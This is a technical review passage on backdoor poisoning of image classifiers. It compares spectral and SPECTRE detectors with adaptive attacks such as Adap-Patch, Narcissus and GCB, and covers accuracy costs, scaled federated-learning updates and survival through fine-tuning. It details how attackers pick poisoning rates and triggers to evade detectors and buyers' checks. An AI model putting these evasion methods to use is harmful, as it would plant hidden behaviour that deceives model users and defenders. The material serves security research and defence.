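*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) introduced the standard spectral detector. When an attacker adds a trigger to images of aeroplanes and relabels them as birds, the "bird" class contains two populations, real birds and aeroplanes with the trigger. The trigger is the only feature that connects these aeroplanes to the "bird" label, so training tends to amplify it into a strong signal in the network's later layers.

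The defender trains a network on the suspect data and then takes each class in turn:

1. Collect the feature vector h_i of every image with that label.
2. Subtract the class mean h̄ from each vector.
3. Find the direction v in which the centred vectors vary most, which is the top singular direction of the matrix they form.
4. Score each image by how far it lies from the mean along that direction:

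$$\tau_i=\big((h_i-\bar h)\cdot v\big)^2$$

The defender estimates the maximum number of poisoned images, deletes 1.5 times that many images, starting with the highest scores, and trains a new network on the rest.

Tran and colleagues tested spectral detection on CIFAR-10 with a small ResNet. They added 250 or 500 poisoned images to a class of 5,000, making up about 0.5% or 1% of the training set. In 9 of the 16 runs in their main results, the method deleted every poisoned image. The worst run left 57 of 250, but the attack success rate still fell from 74.2% to 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a network trained without the backdoor. Clean accuracy stayed at 92 to 93% throughout. The same test on raw pixels failed because ordinary photographs vary too much for a small trigger to stand out.

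The method seems to work because the trigger creates a new direction of greatest spread and pushes the old one into second place. The two largest singular values, which measure the spread along each direction, were 1,194 and 1,116 for clean birds. With poisoned aeroplanes added, they were 1,613 and 1,207.

### How much poison shows up?

Spreading the shift over many neurons amounts to rotating it. If an orthogonal matrix U rotates all the feature vectors, the top direction rotates with them, and every score stays the same:

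$$\big(U(h_i-\bar h)\cdot Uv\big)^2=\big((h_i-\bar h)\cdot v\big)^2$$

The earlier example had 512 independent features with a variance of 1 and a trigger that shifted them by a total distance of 3. Let e be the share of poisoned images among those with the target label, which is usually much higher than the poisoning rate for the whole dataset. A formula that Tran and colleagues derive for mixed populations gives the extra variance along the direction of the shift:

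$$3^2\,e(1-e)=9e(1-e)$$

A sample of n images also varies by chance, so in 512 dimensions some direction will appear to have high variance even without a real effect. Baik and Silverstein's *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models* derives how large a real effect must be to change the largest measured variance. For 512 features, the extra variance must exceed roughly √(512/n).

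| Poisoned images | All images with the target label | Extra variance | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 7,500 | 2.0 | 0.26 | visible |
| 50 | 5,050 | 0.09 | 0.32 | hidden |

On CIFAR-10, these rows correspond to poisoning rates of 5% and 0.1%. The crossover is at about 190 poisoned images. An attacker who wants to keep all 2,500 poisoned images would have to cut the shift from 3 to about 1.1.

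A defender who sees a spectral signature can still pick out the wrong images. With 2,500 poisoned images, the class mean moves towards them, so clean images lie on average 1 standard deviation from it and poisoned ones 2. If the features follow a normal distribution, deleting the 3,750 images with the highest scores removes about three quarters of the poisoned images and 38% of the clean ones. Tran and colleagues prove near-complete separation only when the squared shift is at least 6/e, which here requires a shift of at least 4.2 standard deviations.

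This illustration is idealised. Real features are correlated, often heavy-tailed, and vary far more in some directions than in others. A shift is harder to notice along a direction in which clean images already vary widely. The shift is also not fixed, because the network learns it from the poisoned images and may learn a different one when there are fewer of them.

### Whitening the features

Spectral Signatures can miss poisoned images when clean variance is uneven, even if the shift lies in a low-variance direction. Suppose clean images have a variance of 25 in one direction and 1 in another, and the poison adds 2 to the second. The method picks the direction with the most variance, so it will choose the first, where the variance is 25 rather than 3, and score the images on something unrelated to the trigger. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) found that this is common in real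 networks.

Their detector first rescales the features so that clean images vary equally in every direction, a step called whitening:

$$\tilde h_i=\hat\Sigma^{-1/2}(h_i-\hat\mu)$$

Here μ̂ and Σ̂ are estimates of the mean and covariance of the clean images. In the example, the variances become 1 and 3, so the poisoned direction stands out. The defender has no set of images known to be clean, so SPECTRE estimates the mean and covariance with robust estimators, which limit the influence of a minority of bad points. It first reduces the number of dimensions, because 5,000 images are too few to estimate a covariance for 4,096 features. The final score gives the most weight to directions with the most excess variance, without relying on the top one alone.

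Hayase and colleagues trained a 32-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, using a single coloured pixel as the trigger and relabelling trucks as deer. The last two columns show the attack success rate (ASR) after the defender deletes the suspicious images and retrains.

| Poisoned images | ASR, no defence | ASR after Spectral Signatures | ASR after SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 0.1% |
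| 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 0.0% |

With 125 poisoned images, Spectral Signatures made the backdoor stronger because it deleted clean images and left the poisoned ones. Whitening accounts for much of the improvement in detection. In a separate test with the same number of poisoned images, the detector found none of them without whitening, 51 when whitening used an ordinary covariance estimate, and 124 when it used a robust estimate.

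With 250 images, Spectral Signatures appears to perform worse here than in the tests by Tran and colleagues, where it removed most of the poisoned images at the same poisoning level on a similar network. The triggers and class pairs differed, and the method may be sensitive to both.

An attacker could evade Spectral Signatures by poisoning fewer images and still have a working backdoor. Hayase and colleagues put the range where this works at roughly 64 to 256 poisoned images, since the attack was too weak with fewer and reliably detected with more. In their tests, SPECTRE stopped attacks in this range. It also defeated an attack that marks different groups of poisoned images with different pixels, then shows all the pixels together at test time. With three pixels and 500 poisoned images, the ASR was 99.0% before any defence, 97.0% after Spectral Signatures and zero after SPECTRE.

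Hayase and colleagues also tested an attack that keeps the correct labels but distorts deer images so that the network has to rely on a watermark to classify them. With only 62 such images, the attack success rate was 85.6%. Spectral Signatures deleted none of the 62, but SPECTRE deleted all of them.

SPECTRE doesn't always perform this well. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) studies attacks on distilled datasets, which are small synthetic training sets that stand in for much larger ones. SPECTRE separated poisoned from clean samples on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, but not on CIFAR-10. On STL10, another image dataset, its accuracy never exceeded 50%, even though the researchers specified which class to check.

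Some attacks evade spectral detectors by shifting features less. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) uses poisoned images that show no trigger and have plausible labels. When 100 of the 800 images in a class were poisoned, Spectral Signatures found none of them for most of the class pairs tested and about half for one pair, again with the target class known in advance. It missed them because their features overlapped with those of the clean images. A low poisoning rate can't explain the misses, since one image in eight is a large share.

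### Weakening the link between trigger and label

In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) tried to reduce the shift in a data-poisoning attack. They reasoned that an ordinary backdoor teaches the network a very simple rule: predict the target class whenever the trigger is present, whatever else the image shows. Such a rule needs a strong signal to override everything else, and the detectors find that signal.

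The Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend attacks add the trigger to some extra training images but keep their correct labels. A network that relied on the trigger alone would misclassify these images, so it has to combine the trigger with what the image shows. This weakens both the signal that spectral detectors look for and the attack itself. To recover some of the lost attack success rate, the attacker uses weakened and varied triggers in the training data and the full trigger at test time. Adap-Patch uses small patches as triggers, and Adap-Blend uses the faint second image from the older Blend attack.

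Qi and colleagues trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with 150 relabelled images per attack, plus 150 correctly labelled triggered images for Adap-Blend and 300 for Adap-Patch. The defender had access to the whole poisoned training set.

| Attack | Clean accuracy | ASR | Poisoned images SPECTRE deleted | ASR after SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.5% | 99.9% | 100% | 0.8% |
| Blend | 91.7% | 89.0% | 96.4% | 5.7% |
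| Adap-Blend | 91.6% | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |
| Adap-Patch | 91.5% | 97.5% | 0% | 94.8% |

A clean model scored 92.0%, so neither attack lowered clean accuracy by more than half a point. Spectral Signatures did slightly better than SPECTRE. It deleted 13.3% of the relabelled images for Adap-Blend and 10.0% for Adap-Patch, leaving attack success rates (ASR) of 62.0% and 93.1%, respectively.

Adap-Patch lost only 2.4 points of ASR compared with BadNets, but the comparison favors Adap-Patch because it uses two full-strength patches at test time. When Tajalli and colleagues measured both triggers on CIFAR-10, the mean squared change in pixel values was nearly six times as large for Adap-Patch as for BadNets. Part of the tradeoff for hiding the training images therefore comes at test time, when the trigger is harder to get past anyone who looks at the input.

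The best evidence that hiding weakens the backdoor comes from another experiment, in which Qi and colleagues held the 150 relabelled images of Adap-Blend fixed and varied only the number of correctly labelled ones.

| Correctly labelled triggered images | ASR | Poisoned images SPECTRE deleted | ASR after SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.0% | 67.3% | 9.1% |
| 50 | 86.5% | 45.3% | 29.2% |
| 100 | 83.9% | 37.1% | 37.9% |
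| 150 | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |
| 200 | 74.1% | 0% | 78.2% |
| 300 | 65.6% | 0% | 57.9% |
| 450 | 56.5% | 0% | 62.8% |

Up to 200 images, the attacker loses about 15 points of ASR, while the share of the poison that SPECTRE deletes falls from two thirds to zero. Beyond that, ASR keeps falling with no further gain in stealth against this detector. An attacker who expects SPECTRE does much better by accepting the lower ASR, since the defense cuts the backdoor that starts at 89.0% to 9.1%.

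How much hiding from detectors weakens the backdoor depends on the attack's design. Without the weakened and varied training triggers, the ASR was 52.1% and SPECTRE removed 28.0% of the poisoned samples, both worse than for the full attack. Since these triggers improved both stealth and ASR, better ones might weaken the backdoor even less.

Poisoning fewer images was a much worse tradeoff. Cutting the plain Blend attack from 150 poisoned images to 50 reduced its ASR from 89.0% to 69.7%, and SPECTRE still removed 84.0% of the poison. A low poisoning rate is still necessary to evade detection, though. Qi and colleagues found that both adaptive attacks became much easier to detect with about 1,000 relabelled images, as the variance calculation would suggest.

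Neither attack completely erases the difference between poisoned and clean images. When the researchers used the true labels to find the plane that best divides the two groups, the groups were still distinct but much closer together.

### Other datasets, and backdoors that never took hold

Tajalli and colleagues retested both attacks on ResNet18 and three more datasets. The table shows the ASR at two poisoning rates, with BadNets for comparison.

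| Dataset | Adap-Patch, 5% | Adap-Patch, 0.3% | Adap-Blend, 5% | Adap-Blend, 0.3% | BadNets, 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 30.1% | 92.2% | 53.9% | 87.9% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.7% | 3.0% | 90.6% | 82.0% | 99.8% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 41.6% | 0.3% | 96.4% | 81.6% | 94.0% |
| Imagenette | 20.2% | 0.6% | 94.9% | 54.4% | 86.7% |

On CIFAR-10, more poison made both attacks weaker. Thousands of correctly labelled triggered images probably teach the network to ignore the trigger, while a few hundred only weaken its association with the target label. On the other three datasets, Adap-Patch at 0.3% failed completely, while BadNets worked well. Qi and colleagues had evidently found a setting that suits CIFAR-10, and an attacker who can't see the victim's training would struggle to find the right one for each new dataset.

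These failed backdoors leave small footprints, as the failed BppAttack backdoor in the first section did. The silhouette score measures how well poisoned and clean images separate into two groups, and a score near zero means the groups overlap. Adap-Patch at 0.3% on Imagenette scored −0.046, among the lowest in the study, but the network had hardly learned to respond to the trigger.

Tajalli and colleagues rank Adap-Patch as the attack with the smallest feature footprint overall, and it still ranks first when they exclude weak backdoors. But only two of the eight Adap-Patch models have an attack success rate above 60%, and only one is above 80%.

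That one model, on CIFAR-10 at 0.3%, had a silhouette score of 0.050, compared with 0.355 for BadNets. A different measure, which uses test images with the trigger rather than the poisoned training images, gave a much smaller gap, with 1.91 for Adap-Patch and 2.54 for BadNets. The smaller gap fits the design, since the attacker weakens the trigger only in training. A defender who checks incoming images at run time may still have a sizeable shift to detect.

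Narcissus, the data-poisoning attack from the previous section, did at least as well without any correctly labelled images from other classes. At a poisoning rate of 0.3% on CIFAR-10, it had a silhouette score of −0.007, an ASR of 98.9% and the same clean accuracy as a clean model. Because its trigger resembles the target class, its poisoned images start out close to the clean ones. This is evidence that a high ASR doesn't require separable features, at least in this setting. It is weaker evidence about detection, because SPECTRE found every poisoned image in the correctly labelled attack that Hayase and colleagues tried, and a low silhouette score doesn't rule out a signal that whitening would amplify. At the same poisoning rate, Narcissus reached an ASR of only 33.1% on CIFAR-100 and 13.6% on Imagenette.

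### Does a hidden backdoor survive repair less well?

When Xu and Koffas tested Adap-Blend on ResNet18 and CIFAR-10, its attack success rate (ASR) fell from 99.7% to an average of 66.1% after pruning and 33.3% after fine-tuning. BadNets averaged 33.9% after pruning and 29.8% after fine-tuning. Adap-Blend therefore survived pruning better than BadNets and fine-tuning about as well. Xu and Koffas still consider Adap-Blend a solved problem for defenders because several recent repair methods remove it.

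An ASR of 99.7% is far above the 76.5% that Qi and colleagues measured for their stealthy version and the 53.9% that Tajalli and colleagues found at a 5% poisoning rate, so the three groups were probably testing rather different backdoors. If Xu and Koffas used 5%, as they did for most attacks, the backdoor that survived pruning was trained on far more poisoned data than the one that escaped SPECTRE. The stealthy version might fade sooner under fine-tuning because its initial link between trigger and label is weaker, but these experiments can't show whether it would.

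### Attackers who control the training

An attacker who controls training can reduce the shift directly. Tan and Shokri (2020) and Doan and colleagues (2021) added a term to the training loss that penalizes the distance between the features of triggered and clean images. This distance serves as the detection term in the weighted sum from the first section. Qi and colleagues say such attacks make the two groups indistinguishable in the model's features, which their own data-poisoning attacks do not achieve.

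In principle, hiding from spectral detectors need not reduce the ASR. The output layer's predictions depend only on the features it receives. If triggered images have exactly the same feature distribution as clean images of the target class, the output layer must assign both to that class equally often, so the ASR equals the model's accuracy on that class. The penalty would reduce the ASR only if it moved the features of triggered cat images back towards those of ordinary cats instead of towards those of birds, the target class.

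Matching features in the last layers doesn't guarantee persistence, because it doesn't limit how the earlier layers produce those features. A few strong channels might turn the trigger into bird-like features, and pruning those channels would remove the backdoor. Xu and Koffas found prominent channels in earlier attacks, including those whose designers controlled the training. They attribute this to the attackers' choice of objective, since none of these attacks was designed to limit such channels. Nothing in the results suggests that hiding the features makes prominent channels unavoidable.

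Attackers who control training don't always hide the backdoor's features, either. Qi and colleagues list DFST, a 2021 attack that operates in the network's feature space, among those that aim to reduce separation. At a 5% poisoning rate, Tajalli and colleagues found that DFST had an ASR of at least 99.5% on all four datasets. Its silhouette scores ranged from 0.485 to 0.64, roughly level with BadNets on three datasets and well above it on Tiny-ImageNet.

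Avoiding Spectral Signatures or SPECTRE may be wasted effort for this kind of attacker, because a buyer of finished weights has no poisoned images to score. The buyer can run their own clean images through the model, but these contain no poisoned group to find. Hiding the features could still help the attacker against FeatureRE, which needs only the model and clean images.

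## Does a strongly implanted backdoor lower clean accuracy?

An attacker can implant a backdoor more strongly by poisoning more of the training data or by making larger changes to the weights. When many parties train one model together, the attacker can also submit a larger update. When Gu and colleagues multiplied the weights of the trigger neurons by 100, their model lost 15.5 points of clean accuracy. Most later attacks lowered clean accuracy far less, but a few lowered it by several points.

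### How a backdoor can damage the ordinary task

Wrong labels are one way a backdoor can lower clean accuracy. If an attack adds a trigger to cat images and relabels them as birds, those examples contradict the rest of the training data. When the trigger is conspicuous, the network can learn to associate it with the bird label and still learn what a cat looks like. When the trigger is faint, the image is close to an ordinary cat image with the wrong label. Each relabeled image also leaves the network with one fewer correct example.

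A backdoor can also take over parts of the network used for the ordinary task. This matters most when attackers edit the weights after training, because without further training the rest of the network can't compensate.

Finally, some ordinary images may contain the trigger by chance. Let q be the share of test images that belong to other classes and happen to contain it, and let a be the share of those images that the model now gets wrong because of the backdoor. This effect alone then costs

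$$\text{accuracy lost} = q\,a$$

Hardly any stop signs carry a yellow square, so q is close to zero for BadNets, and even a perfect ASR causes almost no loss of clean accuracy in this way. The loss can be large when the trigger is common in ordinary photographs.

### Losses on four datasets

Tajalli and colleagues trained ResNet18 from scratch on four datasets and measured its clean accuracy with and without each backdoor. The poisoning rate was 5% except where the table lists a different rate.

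| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.7% | 73.3% | 59.21% | 87.7% |
| BadNets | 94.5% | 72.9% | 58.37% | 88.3% |
| Adap-Patch | 93.9% | 70.9% | 56.97% | 87.6% |
| DFST | 95.0% | 73.6% | 59.23% | 88.7% |
| WaNet | 93.4% | 66.8% | 57.88% | 86.6% |
| WaNet, 0.3% (2% on CIFAR-10) | 93.5% | 66.6% | 58.64% | 79.1% |
| DFBA (edits weights, no poisoned data) | 94.3% | 72.0% | 55.95% | 87.6% |

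On CIFAR-10, 17 of their 19 backdoored models, including both Grond models, scored within a point of the clean one. The other two were WaNet models. Xu and Koffas found somewhat larger losses with the same network and dataset, up to 2.0 points excluding DFBA, though their clean model comes from a separate test.

A backdoor can have a high ASR without lowering clean accuracy. DFST's trigger almost always worked, yet the DFST models in the table were slightly more accurate than the clean ones on every dataset. BadNets had a perfect ASR and matched the clean model's accuracy with 0.3% of the CIFAR-10 training data poisoned, so poisoning 5% had no added benefit for the attacker.

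More poison seems to lower clean accuracy slightly. Tajalli and colleagues trained models with four label-changing attacks (BadNets, Blend, Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend) at poisoning rates of 5% and 0.3% on all four datasets. In 14 of those 16 pairs, the model with more poison was less accurate, by between 0.2 and 1.8 points. A difference this small means little in a single pair, but chance would rarely produce so many in the same direction. The loss averaged about 1 point on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet and less than half a point on the other two datasets. Some of it may come from having fewer correctly labeled examples, since each CIFAR-100 class has only 500 training images.

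The clean models are an uncertain baseline because Tajalli and colleagues trained each configuration in the table only once. On Imagenette, 12 of the 19 backdoored models had higher clean accuracy than the clean model, by up to 1.2 points. A backdoor is unlikely to improve a classifier, so the clean run was probably slightly worse than a typical one.

### The two expensive attacks

WaNet's loss of 6.5 points on CIFAR-100 is too large to be noise of this kind. The loss was 6.7 points at a poisoning rate of 0.3%, about one seventeenth of the original rate, so the number of poisoned images doesn't explain it. On Imagenette the lower rate was much worse, with a loss of 8.6 points and an ASR of only 61.0%. WaNet's attacker controls the training, and something in that training procedure may be lowering accuracy. Running the same procedure without poisoned images would show whether it is.

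WaNet is also unstable. When Tajalli and colleagues retrained it on CIFAR-10 with new random seeds, its ASR ranged from 63.6% to 99.8%, so the Imagenette figure may reflect an unlucky run.

DFBA's losses in clean accuracy fit the idea that the backdoor takes over useful parts of the network. It lost 0.1 and 0.4 points on the two datasets with ten classes, 1.3 points on CIFAR-100 and 3.3 points on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. A network that has to distinguish 200 classes probably has fewer neurons to spare for DFBA's path. Four models are weak evidence for this, and the fairest comparison would test the same model immediately before and after the edit.

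Xu and Koffas report a clean accuracy of 88.99% for DFBA on CIFAR-10, while Tajalli and colleagues report 94.3%, although both used ResNet18 and both measured an ASR of 100%. Xu and Koffas most likely inserted the backdoor into a less accurate model. DFBA edits a model without training it, so the edited model's accuracy depends mostly on the original's. Tajalli and colleagues trained all their models for 200 epochs under one schedule, and DFBA ended up 0.4 points below their clean model. Xu and Koffas do not list their settings for DFBA, and for such attacks they used the defaults in the published code. They do not report the model's accuracy before the edit, so this explanation is an inference. If it is right, the 5.8-point gap between DFBA and their clean model is almost no evidence of how much the backdoor itself lowers accuracy.

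### Backdoors that change only labels

Companies often pay outside workers to label their images. A dishonest worker can't alter the images but can mislabel some of them, and an attack that only changes labels is called a clean-image backdoor. Its trigger has to be a feature that some training images already have, such as a particular background colour. The attacker relabels images with that feature as the target class, and at test time adds the feature to any image they want the model to misclassify.

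Such an attack directly lowers clean accuracy. Test images come from the same population as the training images, so some of them also have the feature, and the model misclassifies them. In the formula above, q is roughly the share of images the attacker relabelled. Relabelling 10% of the images outside the target class in CIFAR-10 could therefore lower accuracy by up to 9 points. The actual loss depends on the rule the network learns and may not match the poisoning rate exactly.

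*Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports how much earlier attacks reduced clean accuracy on six image datasets. FLIP, which chooses the labels to change by imitating a model with an ordinary backdoor, often lowered clean accuracy by more than 8 points on average when its attack success rate exceeded 50%.

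Their own attack, GCB, searches for a feature that a network can learn from very few examples. It trains an image generator to produce two versions of each photograph, with and without a feature that the generator learns during training. One network is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones, which keeps the feature natural. A second network, the recogniser, is trained to distinguish the two versions, which makes the feature distinctive. All the networks also receive the true class label, which favours a feature that varies within classes and so interferes less with the ordinary task. The attacker then uses the recogniser to score the real training images and relabels those that show the feature most strongly.

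Xu, Yang and colleagues derive a lower bound on the ASR:

$$\text{ASR} \ge 1-\delta-\varepsilon$$

Here δ is the share of images like the relabelled ones that the model fails to assign to the target class. The total variation distance ε, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how much the generator's triggered images differ from the relabelled photographs. A distinctive feature lowers δ and a realistic generator lowers ε. The poisoning rate doesn't appear in the bound, but a model trained on too few relabelled images will have a high δ.

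The table gives the ASR for three versions of the attack. The poisoning rate here is the share of images outside the target class that the attacker relabels.

| Dataset and trigger | ASR at 1% | ASR at 0.5% | ASR at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, GCB | 100% | 100% | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10, darkness as the trigger | 42.9% | 11.4% | 2.9% |
| CIFAR-100, GCB | 96.7% | 92.1% | 45.9% |

Clean accuracy fell by less than half a point on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and by less than one point on GTSRB and Tiny-ImageNet. The attack success rate (ASR) was above 90% on all five. At a poisoning rate of 0.5% on CIFAR-10, the attacker relabels 225 images. If the same share of the test images has the feature and the model misclassifies all of them, it makes 45 extra mistakes in 10,000, a loss of 0.45 points. This small loss is what the formula predicts at such a low poisoning rate.

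GCB greatly improves the tradeoff between ASR and clean accuracy but does not remove its cause. Earlier attacks used features that networks learned slowly, so they needed many wrong labels to compensate. The tradeoff remains for GCB on CIFAR-100, where reducing the poisoning rate from 0.5% to 0.1% halves the ASR. Xu, Yang and colleagues report an average accuracy loss of only 0.2 points at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, but an attacker on CIFAR-100 could not combine such a small loss with a high ASR.

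GCB also compares less favourably on a task where each photograph can have several labels. On the VOC07 dataset, with 5% of the data poisoned, GCB had an average ASR of 67.5%, while an older attack called CIB reached 87.5%. However, GCB preserved performance on the ordinary task much better.

GCB also survived most of the nine defences that Xu, Yang and colleagues tried, apparently on CIFAR-10. Its ASR stayed at 100% after six of them, including CLP, and averaged 87.0% over all nine, compared with 11.0% for BadNets. Only MSPC worked well, reducing the ASR to 23.9% while clean accuracy stayed at 91.5%. MSPC looks for poisoned training images by rescaling them and checking how stable the model's predictions are, so a defender needs the training data to use it.

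The attack consists entirely of wrong labels, but CleanLab, a tool that flags labels to which a model assigns low probability, did not isolate the poisoned images when tested. The model's confidence in their wrong labels was as high as its confidence in many correct ones. People could recheck a random sample by hand, but at a poisoning rate of 0.5% on CIFAR-10, they would have to look at about 220 images to expect to find one that was poisoned.

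At test time, the attacker must run each image through the generator and give the generator the image's true class. Xu, Yang and colleagues supplied the true class in every test. The attack suits someone who submits digital files, but it could not be carried out with a sticker on a road sign.

### Scaling up an update in federated learning

In federated learning, many participants train one model without sharing their data. In each round a server sends the current model G to some of the n participants. Each trains it on its own data and returns a model L_i, and the server adds up the changes:

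$$G' = G+\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i (L_i-G)$$

The server's learning rate η sets how much the model changes in each round. A single malicious participant has little influence on the sum of participants' updates, and later rounds soon erase what it added.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, overcame this by multiplying the malicious change by a factor γ. Late in training the honest changes nearly cancel out, so if the attacker has trained a backdoored model X, the server ends up with

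$$G' \approx G+\frac{\gamma\eta}{n}(X-G)$$

In federated learning, an attacker who multiplies their model update by γ = n/η, where n is the number of participants and η is the global learning rate, can replace the shared model with their own in a single round. "How To Backdoor Federated Learning" tested this with ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, using γ = 100 and 100 participants, ten of whom took part in each round. The backdoor made the model classify cars with a natural feature, such as green paint, as birds. Its success rate rose to almost 100% immediately and then gradually declined. An attacker who controlled 1% of the participants did as well as a data poisoner who controlled 20%.

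Bagdasaryan and colleagues (2018) say that their attack did not affect accuracy on the main task, but later studies found that accuracy fell. *Curse or Redemption?* (2021) reports that with factors of 5 and 10, the attack success rate (ASR) rose only slightly and the model's accuracy fell. In *Towards Practical Backdoor Attacks on Federated Learning Systems*, Shi, Ji and colleagues (2024) found that injecting a backdoor into the whole model lowered accuracy by 46.2 points on a face-recognition task and by 21.3 points on a task that predicts whether borrowers will repay. They use this whole-model attack to represent the 2018 method, although they added two techniques to make the backdoor last.

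The formula may explain why the results differ. After a full replacement, the shared model is the attacker's model, so its clean accuracy depends on how well the attacker's data represents everyone else's. In the CIFAR-10 test, each participant had images from a mixture of classes, and the attacker trained gently, starting from the current shared model. In the face-recognition test, all pictures of each person belonged to one participant, so the attacker's data contained no examples of most people. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had the same problem when they used a pixel pattern as the trigger. The attacker needed 20,000 ordinary images, because with fewer, the model classified most inputs as birds.

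An attacker can preserve more clean accuracy by changing less of the model. Shi and colleagues selected neurons that responded to the trigger but changed little from round to round, which the main task presumably uses least. They then trained the backdoor into these neurons alone. With fewer than a fifth of the neurons selected, the drop in clean accuracy in the attack round shrank from 46.2 to 21.4 points on the face task and from 21.3 to 4.3 points on the loan task. After ten more rounds, the drop on the loan task was below 1.1 points and the attack success rate was 94%.

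Changing less of the model also makes the backdoor less persistent. Shi and colleagues attacked a model for detecting retinal disease once, in round 20, and followed the ASR through later rounds. The whole-model backdoor lasted longest but harmed performance on the main task most. With the fewest neurons selected on the face task, the ASR dropped to 43% after further training. Varying the share of neurons therefore shows a tradeoff between persistence and clean accuracy for this method, as varying the weights did for Gu and colleagues.

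Persistence depends on which neurons the attacker chooses as well as how many. In the retinal test, backdoors in the selected neurons faded more slowly than backdoors in randomly chosen ones. *Neurotoxin* (2022) had already used the same idea by attacking parameters that other participants' updates rarely touch. Applied to earlier federated backdoors, this method made them last two to five times as long in most cases. Like spreading a backdoor over many channels, it improves persistence by changing where the backdoor goes, without making the update larger.

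A scaled update is also conspicuous, since a factor of 100 makes the change to the weights 100 times as long. Norm clipping takes advantage of this. The server shortens any change Δ that exceeds a limit S:

$$\Delta \leftarrow \Delta\cdot\min\!\left(1,\frac{S}{\lVert\Delta\rVert_2}\right)$$

Shi and colleagues tested clipping on EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters. An attacker who controlled 1% of the participants achieved almost 100% success without clipping, but needed 10% with it. Clipping therefore slows the attack and forces the attacker to control more participants, but does not stop it, because many small malicious changes can add up.

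Bagdasaryan and colleagues anticipated limits of this kind. Their attacker can scale the update up to the limit, or add a term to the training loss that penalises whatever the server's detector measures, like the detection term in the weighted sum from the first section. On CIFAR-10, the low learning rate that kept the attacker's model close to the shared model also made the backdoor's success drop soon after the attack, before it recovered. A higher rate would have avoided the drop but could have made the update look abnormal.

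Honest participants with unusual data also send unusual updates, so a strict detector would reject some of those updates. Some systems also use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets the server see only the sum of the updates. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that this prevents the server from inspecting individual updates.

### How large a loss can a buyer notice?

Suppose a buyer tests two models, each on its own 10,000 images, and both are truly about 94% accurate. Chance alone makes their scores differ. To tell them apart at the usual 95% level, the buyer needs a difference of at least

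$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2\times0.94\times0.06}{10{,}000}}\approx 0.0066$$

or 0.66 percentage points. With 1,000 images the threshold is about 2.1 points. Testing both models on the same images helps, because only the images that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the comparison. If there are 400 such images among 10,000, the threshold falls to about 0.39 points.

By the first of these standards, a buyer of a CIFAR-10 classifier could not detect the accuracy loss from BadNets, DFBA or GCB. WaNet's loss of 1.3 points would be detectable, as would the larger losses on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, where the thresholds are about 1.2 and 1.4 points.

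Even a detectable difference in clean accuracy doesn't indicate a backdoor. When Tajalli and colleagues retrained BadNets, Blend and BppAttack on CIFAR-10 with new seeds, clean accuracy varied by up to half a percentage point. Changes to the training schedule can shift it more. A larger test set makes each model's measured accuracy more precise but can't remove this variation between models.

Many buyers also have no clean model to compare with. They know the accuracy the supplier advertises, which a dishonest supplier can measure on the backdoored model, and perhaps the scores of other models trained differently. The DFBA model with 88.99% accuracy would look mediocre but not tampered with. The loss of accuracy limits an attacker mainly when the buyer has set a high accuracy target in advance, or when a company trains on outside data and can compare the result with its earlier models.

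Average accuracy can hide damage to one class, as it did with the bomb sticker that Gu and colleagues tried. The contrast was larger in the VOC07 tests, which measured average precision, a score for how well a model ranks images that contain a given object above those that don't. Over all classes, CIB scored 91.8 and GCB scored 93.9. On the class whose labels the attacker had changed, CIB scored 74.8 and GCB scored 93.5.

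On CIFAR-10, a five-point loss in one of the ten classes lowers average accuracy by half a point, which is below the 0.66-point threshold. Checking each class separately is more sensitive to such losses. With 1,000 test images per class, the buyer could detect a loss of about 2.1 points in a class chosen in advance, or about 3 points when checking all ten and allowing for the extra chances of a false alarm. The check is much weaker with more classes. CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class, so one class would have to lose about 12 points before the buyer could distinguish the loss from chance.

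## Does surviving fine-tuning and distillation make a backdoor easier to find?

Many users of vision models download a network that someone else trained on a large dataset, replace its output layer and fine-tune it on their own images. Dunnett and colleagues cite a survey in which 48.1% of respondents relied on third-party models. An attacker who supplies such a model needs a backdoor that survives fine-tuning the attacker can't control or observe. If the backdoor needs a strong, rigid response to the trigger to survive, a careful user might find that response before fine-tuning the model.

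### Why clean data can leave a backdoor in place

Take a single neuron that receives an input z from the previous layer and outputs a = max(0, w·z + b). Fine-tuning changes its weights w in proportion to the gradient of the loss on clean images:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}\;\mathbf{1}[\,w\cdot z+b>0\,]\;z$$

The middle factor is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 otherwise. If the neuron responds only to the trigger, it is inactive on every clean image, so the gradient is zero. The neuron's outgoing weights don't change either, because their gradient is proportional to a. Weight decay still shrinks the neuron's weights at every step, but slowly. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 0.0001, 10,000 steps shrink a weight by about 0.1%.

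Real backdoors rarely use neurons this silent, and changes in earlier layers alter those neurons' inputs. In Xu and Koffas's tests, plain fine-tuning reduced the attack success rate of BadNets to 44%. This reduction is a side effect, because training on the clean loss doesn't consistently weaken the response to the trigger.

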